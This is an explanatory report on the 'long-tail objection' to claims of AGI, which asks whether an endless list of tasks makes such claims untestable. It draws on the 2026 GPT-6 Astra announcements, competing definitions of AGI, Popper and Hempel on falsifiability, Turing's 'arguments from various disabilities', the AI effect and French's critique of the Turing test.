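# The long-tail objection to AGI: does an endless list of failures make the claim untestable?

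## The argument and the definitions of AGI it is aimed at

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with broad ability at roughly the human level or above. Definitions differ on how broad and how high, but nearly all of them cover a very large number of tasks. The long-tail objection is that this breadth lets a critic answer every success by naming another task that the system fails. If the supply of tasks never runs out, no evidence could confirm that AGI has arrived or refute a critic who replies "not yet". The name comes from statistics, where a long tail is the many rare items that remain after the few common ones. With AI, the common items are jobs such as writing code or summarising a document, and the tail is everything else that a person might have to do.

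The dispute became more concrete on 3 September 2026, when the AI company OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He had been less definite before the launch in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He added that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but that this had not happened.

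Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put it more bluntly on 6 September, when he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reproduces the post, most of the rest of which concerned the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained Astra and the further chips to come. TechSpot (2026) pointed out that this was his second such declaration of the year. His grounds had changed since March, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed. He was then answering a question about whether an AI could build a technology company worth $1 billion, a test that Fortune (2026) called very unusual.

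AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests researchers have proposed over the decades, found no definition, test or threshold of evidence in either man's September statement. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) credits Brockman with a definition, OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase doesn't specify what to measure. The same article describes Nvidia's financial interest in the claim, including the $30 billion it put into OpenAI in February, and rightly adds that none of this makes the claim false.

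Critics answered by naming things that Astra could not do, or that they expected it could not do. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra cannot. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but pointed to ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of them. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Marcus's reply that Huang's post offered "no evidence and no definitions". A supporter of the claim could fairly ask both critics whether they would accept the next model as AGI if it did everything they had mentioned, or would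 name something else.

### The objection step by step

In this report, the task domain is the set of tasks that a definition of AGI covers. The reference human is the person or group with whom the definition compares the system, such as a median adult, an expert, or all humans taken together.

1. A system is AGI only if it can do every task in the task domain at least as well as the reference human.
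2. The task domain is an open list: nobody has written it down in full, and anyone may add to it.
3. At any given time testers have tried the system on a finite number of tasks, so part of the domain remains untried.
4. Success on the tasks that testers have tried does not guarantee success on the others.
5. Whatever the system has done so far, a critic is free to name a further task, either one that it fails or one that nobody has tried.
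6. Therefore no record of successes, however long, can confirm that the system is AGI, or refute a critic who maintains that it is not.

The conclusion contains two complaints, and people who raise the objection often mean only one. The first, which is about evidence, is that supporters can never confirm AGI. It needs only the first four premises, and it would hold even if every critic were scrupulous and patient, because the problem is how much the claim covers.

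The other complaint is that critics can never be wrong. Logically, this adds nothing, because refuting "it is not AGI" is the same as confirming "it is AGI". In practice, it is a complaint about critics' conduct, and it depends on the fifth premise. A critic who can choose the next task after seeing the last result never risks being proved wrong. This complaint also has a different remedy, which is for critics to write down in advance what would change their minds. They can do this while the list of tasks stays open. Marcus and Brundage did something close to this. AGI Society reports that they named ten very different tasks and specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. If a system succeeded on eight, Marcus would be in an awkward position if he still denied it any generality, but the system would not satisfy the first premise, which requires success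 on every task.

### Benchmark, verifiable, falsifiable

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that different systems take the same test. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* likens benchmarks to student exams. The most prominent benchmark in the Astra launch was ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. Astra did so well that Brockman called the benchmark saturated, meaning that scores had reached the top of the scale. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI. The two statements are compatible because a score only measures performance on the benchmark's tasks, and the fourth premise casts doubt on generalizing from those to all other tasks.

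A claim is verifiable, in the strict sense used here, if people could make an observation that would show it to be true, and falsifiable if they could make one that would show it to be false. Many ordinary claims are both. For example, OpenAI says that Astra can draft a tax return from an employee's wage form, and anyone with a wage form and access to the model can check. One example of a trivial task that Astra fails would verify Walsh's prediction, but a thousand attempts without such an example would not falsify it, because he could always propose another task. One failure would falsify a claim of AGI, as the first premise defines it, but no number of successes would verify it. This doesn't settle how likely either claim is, because people can have very good evidence for something they cannot verify in the strict sense.

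### What the definitions actually require

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which many definitions of AGI now in use do not contain in that form.

The widest definition of AGI is the original one, which Science News describes as an autonomous computer that could do any task a human could, including physical ones such as making a cup of coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field narrowed the term, first to tasks a person could do at a computer and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones among them. Many writers have kept the word "any" but dropped the physical work, defining AGI as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can.

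OpenAI's charter, as quoted by Fox Business, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less breadth than the widest definition, since "most" allows for many failures, but a higher level of performance, since the system has to beat humans rather than just match them.

*The AGI Paradox*, an essay on a personal website, gives two more definitions. One, from Wikipedia, is a system that matches or surpasses human intelligence across "virtually all cognitive tasks". The other is a system with the versatility of a well-educated adult across knowledge, perception and executive control (roughly, the ability to plan and to keep to a plan). ARC Prize focuses instead on learning, and its stated aim is to measure progress toward systems that acquire new skills efficiently. By that standard, AGI would roughly be a system that can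 learn any skill a human can, with about as little practice.

| Definition | Tasks in the domain | Share required | Reference human | What one failure proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any task a human can do | All tasks, or all intellectual ones | Every one | Unstated | The system is not AGI, if the reference human can do the task |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks | Mental tasks | Nearly every one | Unstated | Little, unless it belongs to a large group of failures |
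| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | More than half | "Humans", perhaps those who now do the work | Almost nothing |
| A well-educated adult's versatility | Knowledge, perception, executive control | A match across these areas | One well-educated adult | Much if a whole area of ability is missing, little if a single task is |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | Skills new to the system | Any that a human can acquire | A human learner | Nothing until the system has had a chance to learn the skill |

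### Any, most and virtually all

Suppose a system succeeds at 970 of 1,000 tasks and fails at 30. Under a definition with "any", the system is not AGI, and a single failure would have been enough to show that. Under a definition with "most", it qualifies easily, and a thirty-first failure would not change that. Under "virtually all", the result depends on whether a 3% failure rate is low enough, and the phrase doesn't set a threshold.

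The word "most" weakens the objection considerably, because the critic must now show a pattern of failure rather than a single case. But "most" requires a way of counting tasks, and an open list does not supply one. Suppose that one of the 30 failures is "repair household appliances", and that a critic divides it into 1,000 separate repairs, all of which the system fails. The list now has 1,999 entries, and the system succeeds at 970 of them, which is less than half, although the system has not changed. A supporter could raise the success rate in the same way by dividing up one of the successes.

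Weighting tasks by their economic value, as the charter's wording suggests, would stop this manoeuvre, because splitting a trade into a thousand small repairs does not increase its total value. But Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, labour markets, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A system could therefore start or stop counting as AGI because pay in some occupation had changed. Johnson also asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

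### Which human?

Johnson also asked about OpenAI's other phrase, "generally smarter than humans": "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Whether a failure counts against a model can depend on the answers. For example, being unable to plan a difficult surgical operation counts against a model if it is compared with a surgeon, but not if it is compared with a median adult, who cannot plan one either.

"Any task a human can do" can mean either any task that a typical human can do or any task that at least one human can do. The second reading requires a system to match the best surgeon, the best composer and the best structural engineer at once, which no human has ever done. *The AGI Paradox* calls this a double standard, since nobody concludes that the mathematician Terence Tao lacks general intelligence because he cannot perform surgery, compose symphonies or engineer skyscrapers. This is a good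 objection to critics who switch between the two readings without saying so. It does not apply to Walsh, who uses an eight-year-old as the standard, because a median adult, an expert and humanity as a whole can all do any task that a child finds trivial. Forrester, however, objects that several of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet look more like superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond the human level, than like AGI.

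The breadth of tasks a system can do is separate from its level of skill at them. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (systems that learn from text to predict the next word) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, takes breadth alone as the criterion and concludes that AGI arrived with those early models, a view he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig published in 2023. By that criterion, most failures are irrelevant because they show a low level of skill without reducing breadth.

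A definition based on learning also changes what counts as evidence. Under such a definition, it is no objection that a system cannot do something today, since people cannot do most things until someone teaches them. A failure would count if the system could not learn the task from the amount of practice that is enough for a person. Some successes would also count for less. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet to reach the level of today's models. On that view, a model that needed that much text could do very well on every task anyone tried and still fall short.

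The objection also does not apply to some definitions of AGI. Nvidia and Huang have in the past defined AGI as a system that scores in the top tier on professional certifications and standardised tests, as Fox Business notes. Once someone specifies the exams and the pass mark, the list of requirements is closed and anyone can check whether a system meets them. The drawback is that an examination board then decides what counts as general intelligence, and a system could qualify while failing at things that every exam candidate does without thinking.

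### Four responses

Some people, including Agüera y Arcas, grant that AGI is here and treat the remaining failures as the ordinary gaps of a general intelligence. Forrester does the same, using criteria it published in 2025. Others take the failures as evidence that AGI has not arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that claims of AGI confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Others would give up the concept, such as the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht, who told Science News that he does not think it matters whether current models are generally intelligent. The remaining response is to rewrite the definition so that a test can settle the question, with the tasks and the pass mark fixed before anyone sees the results.

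## What can be proved or refuted about a claim to do every task

"AGI has arrived" combines a definition of AGI with a claim that some system meets it. Someone who answers "not yet" denies that claim, possibly using a different definition. People who call AGI untestable seldom say whether they mean the definition, the claim or the denial, and evidence bears on each differently.

### A definition is a proposal

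A definition of AGI is neither true nor false. The philosopher Carl Hempel made this point about another term in a 1950 essay reprinted in the anthology *Logical Positivism*. He argued that someone who replaces a vague idea with a precise one is proposing a way to use words, which can be inadequate but not false. Hempel wanted a new definition to stay reasonably close to what people already mean and to help them state a consistent theory. Defining AGI as the ability to win at chess would be inadequate on both counts.

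Evidence can falsify only statements, such as "GPT-6 Astra is AGI" or "a system that meets OpenAI's charter will exist by the end of 2027". It can't falsify a concept, whether that concept is AGI or mammal, so it is a mistake to complain that the concept of AGI is unfalsifiable.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that most definitions of AGI look like descriptions but are stipulations with hidden parameters. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Using sources from 2024 and 2025, the paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. Only the definitions based on performance supported the claim. Definitions based on a classification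 of capabilities, on psychological testing or on learning new skills did not, and the economic ones gave no verdict without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are weak evidence. Still, changing the definition was enough to change the answer, even though the evidence about the systems stayed the same.

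A supporter and a critic with different definitions may therefore both be right. A problem arises if one of them changes definition halfway through the argument. Karl Popper, the philosopher most closely associated with falsifiability, addressed this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959). In the first chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, he concedes that anyone can rescue a statement from refutation by redefining one of its terms. In a later chapter, *Falsifiability*, he proposes that people may change a definition if the change is useful, but must then treat the result as a new theory and examine it afresh. Under this rule, a supporter who retreats from "any task" to "most tasks" after a failure has given up the original claim, and a critic who raises the standard after a success has not shown that the system failed to meet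 the old one.

### One failure against a thousand successes

Suppose that both sides accept the strictest definition, on which an AGI can do every task in the task domain. Call the domain D and the system S. The supporter's claim is then universal, meaning that it is about every member of a set:

*For every task t in D, S can do t.*

The critic's denial is existential, meaning that it asserts that at least one case exists:

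*There is a task t in D that S cannot do.*

Popper based his account of testing on a difference between these two forms. No number of reports of single cases can entail a universal statement, but one report can contradict it, which is why failures and successes count so unequally. If drafting a contract is in D and S cannot draft one, the claim that S can do everything in D is false.

One failure proves the claim that there is some task a system cannot do, but no number of successes refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example of "unicorns exist", which nobody can refute by failing to see a unicorn in a particular place.

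"Not yet AGI" is therefore unfalsifiable when the list of tasks is open-ended. A critic who has found a failure has already proved the claim, so its unfalsifiability matters only when a critic insists that a failure must exist but cannot produce one.

An illustration from 1957 shows how little such a critic is saying. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, imagines someone who claims that there is a mermaid in a certain region. If he can search the whole region, he should expect to find her. If he can search only a random tenth of it, his chance is 0.1. As the region grows his chance falls, and once it has no boundary the claim gives him no reason to expect anything. The same arithmetic applies to tasks. If exactly one task on a list of 1,000 defeats the system, a tester who tries 100 at random has a 10% chance of finding it. On a list of a million, the chance is one in 10,000. (A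 critic who says that failures are common, making up 1% of the list for example, is saying something much easier to test, and the question of sampling comes up later in the report.)

Watkins also suggests a way to make such claims refutable, which is to limit the search. In his example, a man is looking for a cure for a disease. No number of failed attempts can refute "a cure exists", but three years of hard research without success would refute "a cure exists that three years of hard research would find". Toby Walsh's prediction that people would find trivial tasks that Astra fails can't be refuted either, because it sets no date. Adding "by next September" would make it refutable.

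The asymmetry disappears when the list of tasks is closed. If D contains 1,000 named tasks, testers can try them all and prove or refute both the claim and its denial. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, notes that this kind of argument for an asymmetry assumes an infinite range of cases. Human tasks may well be finite in number, but testers could never try them all and people keep inventing new ones, so in practice the effect is much the same as if the list were infinite.

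### Did not, or cannot

One failure refutes the universal claim only if it shows that the system *cannot* do the task. Testers observe only that the system did not do it on a particular occasion. Watkins gives the example of a lump of sugar that fails to dissolve in a glass of water. This does not show that sugar is insoluble, since the water may have been too cold or the observer too impatient. Similarly, a model may fail a task it can do because the instructions were ambiguous or because of the harness, the software that controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

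Popper did not think a theory could be strictly refuted in practice either. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) writes that people can always call an experimental result unreliable, or expect its discrepancy with the theory to disappear as understanding improves. Defenders of Newton's mechanics often used both replies against Einstein. Popper therefore required an effect that others could reproduce, rather than a few stray observations, to overturn a theory.

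For AGI, this means replacing "S can do t" with something testers can observe, such as "S does t correctly in at least nine of ten attempts, with this harness and these instructions". A single answer, good or bad, would then prove little, but repeated failure under the stated conditions would count against the system.

A supporter may still blame a failure on the test conditions. Popper accepted extra assumptions of this kind if they made the theory easier to test, and distrusted them if they only removed the conflict with the evidence. Suppose a model loses track of a long project and its makers say that the harness gave it no lasting memory. They have proposed a new test if they predict that the model will finish the project once it has that memory, but if they say only that the failure was unfair, they are just protecting the claim.

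### Any skill, given enough training

Some definitions of AGI are about what a system can learn. It is tempting to express them like this:

*For every skill, there is some amount of training after which S has it.*

This sentence combines "every" with "some", so no observation can prove or refute it. Suppose the skill is interpreting between two sign languages, and S still can't do it after 100 hours of practice. This doesn't refute the claim, because 1,000 hours might be enough, or 10,000. If S does learn it after 200 hours, this shows that the claim holds for that skill, but not that it holds for all the others.

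Hempel gave a chemical example with the same structure, the statement that every substance has some solvent. No finite set of observations can prove or refute it. Watkins called these "all-and-some" statements and showed that their denials can't be proved or refuted this way either. To prove that there is a skill that S could never learn, testers would have to try every possible amount of training, and to refute it they would have to test every skill. A critic who names a skill and says that a system will never learn it, however long anyone trains it, can be proved wrong about that skill, but a critic who says only that some such skill exists can't be proved wrong.

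Supporters can shift to an all-and-some claim without mentioning training. "For every task there is a prompt that would get the model to do it" has this form, as does "for every task there is a harness that would make it possible". Someone who starts with "S can do every task", which one failure could refute, and answers each failure this way ends up with a claim that no failure could refute.

A claim that a system S can learn every skill becomes refutable if it specifies how much practice S may need. Watkins contrasted "everybody has a soul-mate", which gives no directions for finding one, with "everybody has a mother to whom an umbilical cord once joined them", which investigators could refute by tracing one person back to a test tube. "S learns every skill with no more practice than a human learner needs" is like the statement about mothers. Nobody could prove it conclusively, because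 it covers every skill, but one skill that people pick up in an afternoon and S does not would refute it. The ARC Prize Foundation's emphasis on efficient learning has this advantage over a claim that a system could learn anything eventually.

| Form of the claim | AGI example | Can observations prove it? | Can observations refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, open list | S can do every task a human can | No | Yes, with one failure |
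| Existential, open list | There is a human task that S cannot do | Yes, with one failure | No |
| Universal or existential, closed list | S can do all 1,000 tasks on this list | Yes | Yes |
| "Most", open list | S outperforms humans at most tasks | No, but a sample may support it | No, but a sample may count against it |
| All-and-some | For every skill, some amount of training is enough for S | No | No |
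| All-and-some with a stated limit | S learns every skill with no more practice than a human needs | No | Yes, with one skill |

The answers about failure assume that both sides agree on what counts as a failure. The row for "most" may seem surprising. A definition that uses "most" is much easier to satisfy than one that uses "every", but in strict logic it is harder to settle, because the untried tasks on an endless list could always change the result. This difficulty comes more from the limits of strict logic than from a weakness in the definition.

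### Proof and confirmation

The argument so far supports only the conclusion that no record of successes can conclusively confirm that a system is AGI. The long-tail objection is the stronger claim that no such record can confirm it at all. But scientific laws are also universal claims over unlimited domains. Nobody has heated every piece of metal, yet we count the law that metals expand when heated as confirmed.

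Hempel gives another reason not to treat conclusive proof as the standard. If a statement had to be provable to be meaningful, "there is a task S cannot do" would be meaningful and its denial would not. If it had to be refutable, the reverse would be true. He thought both results were absurd, since the denial of a meaningful statement must also be meaningful. Popper avoided the problem by using falsifiability to separate science from non-science, and he expressly rejected it as a test of meaning. Neither philosopher's view supports calling "AGI is here" meaningless because nobody can prove it.

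Hempel and Popper disagreed about what a theory gains by passing tests. In a later addition to his essay, Hempel recommended replacing the sharp line between meaningful and meaningless with differences of degree, including how far the available evidence confirms a theory. Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory true or even probable, and held that it shows only that the theory has "proved its mettle" so far. Still, he proposed that scientists should not drop a hypothesis that has stood up to testing without a good reason, such as a refutation or a rival that is easier to test. He also thought that testing never ends, and that anyone who declares a statement finally verified has stopped doing science.

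On either view, people could come to accept a claim of AGI by degrees, and researchers already assign probabilities to machines doing every task. In expert surveys cited by Aguilera Briones, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, with a 10% chance by 2027.

The kind of success matters. Watkins advises anyone who wants to know whether all swans are white to ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen one of another colour, not how many white ones he has seen. Favourable cases are too easy to find, as Hempel himself had shown with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so if every favourable case counts as confirmation, a white shoe confirms that all ravens are black. "S can do whatever a human can do" is likewise equivalent to "whatever S cannot do,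 no human can do either". S cannot predict next year's lottery numbers and neither can anyone else, so this too is a favourable case, but it is worthless as evidence.

Good evidence comes from tests that the system had a real chance of failing. The fifth premise of the objection is that a critic is always free to name another task. Critics who choose tasks because they expect failure are supplying the most severe tests available. Passing these tests is stronger evidence for the claim, so a supporter should want the critics to continue. The freedom to name another task prevents a final proof, but it also produces the tests that can confirm a universal claim, as far as one can be confirmed.

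The comparison with scientific laws has a weakness. Physics gives a reason to expect an untested metal to behave like tested ones, but it is not clear what connects drafting a contract with calming a frightened child. Without a hypothesis about why the system succeeds, a thousand successes may show little more than that it can do those thousand tasks. A supporter who wants them to count as evidence about other tasks could propose, for example, that the system picks up unfamiliar tasks from instructions as readily as people do. Testers can try to refute that hypothesis, and if it survives, it gives some reason for confidence about untried tasks.

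### Whether "every task" specifies anything

This assumes that people can tell which tasks the claim covers. Popper called a theory falsifiable only if it unambiguously divides all possible observation reports into those it rules out and those it allows, and rules out at least one. "All swans are white" passes, even though nobody could list all the swans, because people can recognise a swan. The lack of a rule for what counts as a task is a bigger problem for "every task a human can do" than the length of the list. It is unclear whether comforting a friend is a task, whether it is the same task by telephone, and whether a model that does it well by text has failed.

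*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" cannot define AGI for similar reasons. Humans differ widely in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities into a single level, and no fixed budget of resources for the comparison. The paper concludes that the phrase is a sociological comparison, not a criterion. The expert surveys suggest that the vagueness has practical effects. They gave 2047 for every task, but put even odds on full automation of labour only in 2116. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers, full automation would seem to be close behind. Some of the 69-year gap may reflect the time needed to adopt the machines, but we would also expect a gap if respondents thought of fewer things when asked about "every task" than about "all labour".

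A claim to be the best at every conceivable problem can be refuted without running a test. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no single general-purpose method of learning or optimisation works best on every problem. But few supporters of AGI claim this much, and the theorem doesn't prevent a system from matching humans at everything humans do. The paper also argues that a definition limited to human abilities is not truly general. That is a fair point about the word "general", but it doesn't make such a definition untestable.

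A rule for deciding which tasks count would solve much of the problem, even if the list stayed open. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists a definition with such a rule, under which a fully general agent covers all tasks up to a given level of difficulty, measured by the resources they require. Nobody could write out all those tasks, but people could in principle work out whether a particular task counts. "Any job for which someone received a wage last year" would be a cruder rule, but easier to apply.

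Even without a rule, the claim has some content, because some tasks belong to the domain on any sensible reading, such as following a simple story or noticing that a sum is wrong. A system that reliably failed one of these could not do "every task a human can" in any sensible sense of the phrase. Walsh's appeal to what an eight-year-old finds trivial is sensible because it avoids tasks whose membership is in dispute. If a system failed only at things that some people count as tasks and others do not, there would be no fact for further testing to discover. People would have to decide what they meant, and doubt that they could ever do so for every future case is one argument for giving up the concept.

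### Where the objection still holds

The objection is right about anyone who presents a record of successes as final proof that a system can do every task a human can. But for today's systems, that claim is already false on its widest reading, which includes physical tasks. A model with no robot attached cannot make a cup of coffee, so refuting the claim doesn't require an argument about untried tasks.

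The long-tail objection has much less force against a claim based on OpenAI's charter, which requires only an estimate of how much of the work a system can do. It has no force against a definition that a single measurement can settle. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* cites reports from December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. That may be a poor account of intelligence, but accountants could largely check whether it had been met.

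Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived", in the post that Fox Business reproduced, is harder to test than any of these. Until he specifies a task domain, neither failures nor successes count as evidence about it. If he meant his older standard of exam scores, the objection does not apply. The same demand for a limit applies to supporters who answer every failure by promising that more training or a better prompt would fix it.

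The complaint that critics can never be proved wrong applies to those who say there must be a failure somewhere but set no limit on the search. A critic who names the task, the conditions and the date makes a claim that the next model's results could refute.

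## The case that critics have made "not yet AGI" impossible to refute

People who believe AGI has arrived complain that critics raise the standard after each success, or demand that one system do what no single person can. People were making similar complaints about critics of AI decades before the term AGI existed.

### Turing's list of things a machine could never do

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed what people now call the Turing test. A machine passes if an interrogator who exchanges typed messages with it and a person, both out of sight, can't reliably tell which is which. Turing also answered objections to the idea that machines could think, including a group he called "Arguments from Various Disabilities". People who make these arguments grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far, but insist that nobody will ever make one that does X. His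 examples of X included being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love, learning from experience, doing something really new and enjoying strawberries and cream.

Turing said that people usually offered no support for such claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose and had very little storage. He compared these people to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

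A claim that no machine will ever do X can be refuted if X is clear enough, but Turing worried about what critics would say next. He expected that if he described how a machine could do X, they would be unimpressed, because they would find any mechanical method "really rather base". For example, when people said that a machine could never take them by surprise, he replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated carelessly. He predicted they would answer that the surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He pointed out that critics who say this are no longer talking about surprise and have gone back to asking whether the machine is conscious.

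Near the end of the paper, Turing compared the mind to an onion. When we can explain a mental operation mechanically, we decide it is not the real mind and strip it off like a skin, then do the same with the next one. He asked whether we would ever reach a real mind this way, or only a last skin with nothing in it. He did not offer this as a convincing argument, but it shows one way to make "machines do not think" irrefutable. If explaining an ability disqualifies it, no machine that people understand can ever count as having a mind.

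### The AI effect

The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler described it around 1970 by saying "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". According to *CV*, a page on his website, he is usually misquoted as saying "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet". His remark was about people who define humanity partly by its unique intelligence, and so must say that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. Taken as a definition, his sentence would make "machines are not intelligent" true whatever machines did.

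Wikipedia's *AI effect* quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that every time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "that's not thinking". It also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that once researchers figure out a piece of intelligence, it stops seeming magical and people call it just a computation. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" in this way to keep humans distinct.

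The usual example is chess, which lost much of its standing as a sign of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Many people had assumed that only a good general mind could play chess at that level. Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess, so the assumption was wrong, and critics had good reason to drop chess as a test. Tesler's charge would still apply if they had never admitted the mistake, or if they dropped every later test once a machine passed it while remaining just as confident that machines were not intelligent.

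The Turing test is a better example for supporters, because it was the best-known test of machine intelligence for 75 years. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Scientific American notes that this barely made the news. But some critics had rejected the test long before any machine came close to passing it.

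Companies can also move the line between machines and humans. Musser observes that the field used to redraw it after each advance to keep the two apart, but the leading AI companies now try to erase it.

### The flight test that only seagulls pass

The psychologist Robert French thought that a machine able to pass the Turing test would certainly be intelligent, but he objected that an intelligent machine could easily fail it. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they invent a test. They watch a seagull and a supposed flying machine on two radar screens, run any experiment they like, and certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds would all fail. The philosophers accept that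 "failing the Test proves nothing", because they only want to be sure that whatever passes can fly.

French also explained how an interrogator could expose any machine that had not lived a human life. The day before the test, the interrogator asks a sample of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" would be as a breakfast cereal name, or how well dry leaves would serve as a hiding place. She then asks both candidates 50 to 100 such questions. The one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is almost certainly the human, because the answers depend on associations that people pick up without noticing. Nobody could program all the answers in advance, since there are practically endless made-up words to ask about.

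This is another form of the long tail, but its questions detect differences from humans rather than a lack of intelligence. French imagined a being exactly like us except that its eyes were on its knees. Its associations with bicycles, long trousers and crowded hallways would differ from ours, so the interrogator would eventually expose it, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. A critic who catches a language model rating cereal names oddly has likewise shown only that it differs from us. French (2000) called the test too hard and too anthropocentric to be a reasonable test of general machine intelligence.

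But supporters cannot use French's argument to dismiss every failure. He thought that any intelligence involves forming categories, learning new concepts and seeing analogies, and that questions about these would also expose the machine. A failure can therefore show both that a system is not human and that it lacks something a general intelligence needs. A model that misjudges a nonsense word is like a helicopter that cannot dip in the air as a seagull does, but one that cannot apply a simple new concept after several clear examples is more like an aircraft that cannot stay up.

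GPT-4.5's result does not settle whether French was right that a machine without human experience must fail. Judges who rely on conversation are easier to fool than an interrogator who compares ratings with a poll. But he assumed that a machine could get the associations only by living as we do, and language models have another source for many of them in the enormous amount of human writing they learn from. (The philosopher Daniel Dennett's defence of the test as a quick probe of much wider abilities belongs with the question of sampling, later in the report.)

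### General does not mean perfect

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar argument about the language models of the time. They admitted that these models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes, but held that fixing every flaw, including those that humans share, would mean building a superintelligence. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was far slower and less reliable than its successors but already general-purpose, because people could program it for many kinds of job. They argued that the models were general in the topics, tasks, languages and kinds of data they handled, and above all in their ability to take on a new task from instructions or a few examples.

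They also separated two kinds of criticism. An empirical critic doubts that a method will work, and a system that passes a well-designed test proves that critic wrong. A prescriptive critic says that passing the test is not enough, because the system must also work in a particular way. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that the test should be sufficient, and that people should amend it if it isn't. This concedes a good deal to critics, who can replace a test after a machine has passed it and say they are amending an insufficient one. The essay itself gives them a reason to do so, because a person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things, whereas developers had often tuned a model narrowly to the exam questions.

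Marcus (2023) replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* that breathless predictions about AGI were nothing new and still weren't true. Agüera y Arcas still held his view in September 2026, when he told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". He called language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity because people can ask it to do an open-ended set of things. Both sides therefore agree that the list of tasks is open-ended. Agüera y Arcas thinks this makes the models general, while a critic can always use it to find further tests. He added that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or want to know whether the system is conscious or has a soul. If he is right about them, more successes at ordinary human tasks would not change their minds.

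Chen, Belkin and colleagues made the fullest recent case against the critics in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four San Diego researchers work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they say that general intelligence does not require perfection, since even experts have gaps in their own fields, or universality, since no individual can do every cognitive task. They say it also need not work as the human brain does or exceed human ability.

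They propose to judge machines as we judge people, by evidence that accumulates over several tiers:

- **The Turing-test tier** covers basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **The expert tier** covers gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **The superhuman tier** covers revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make.

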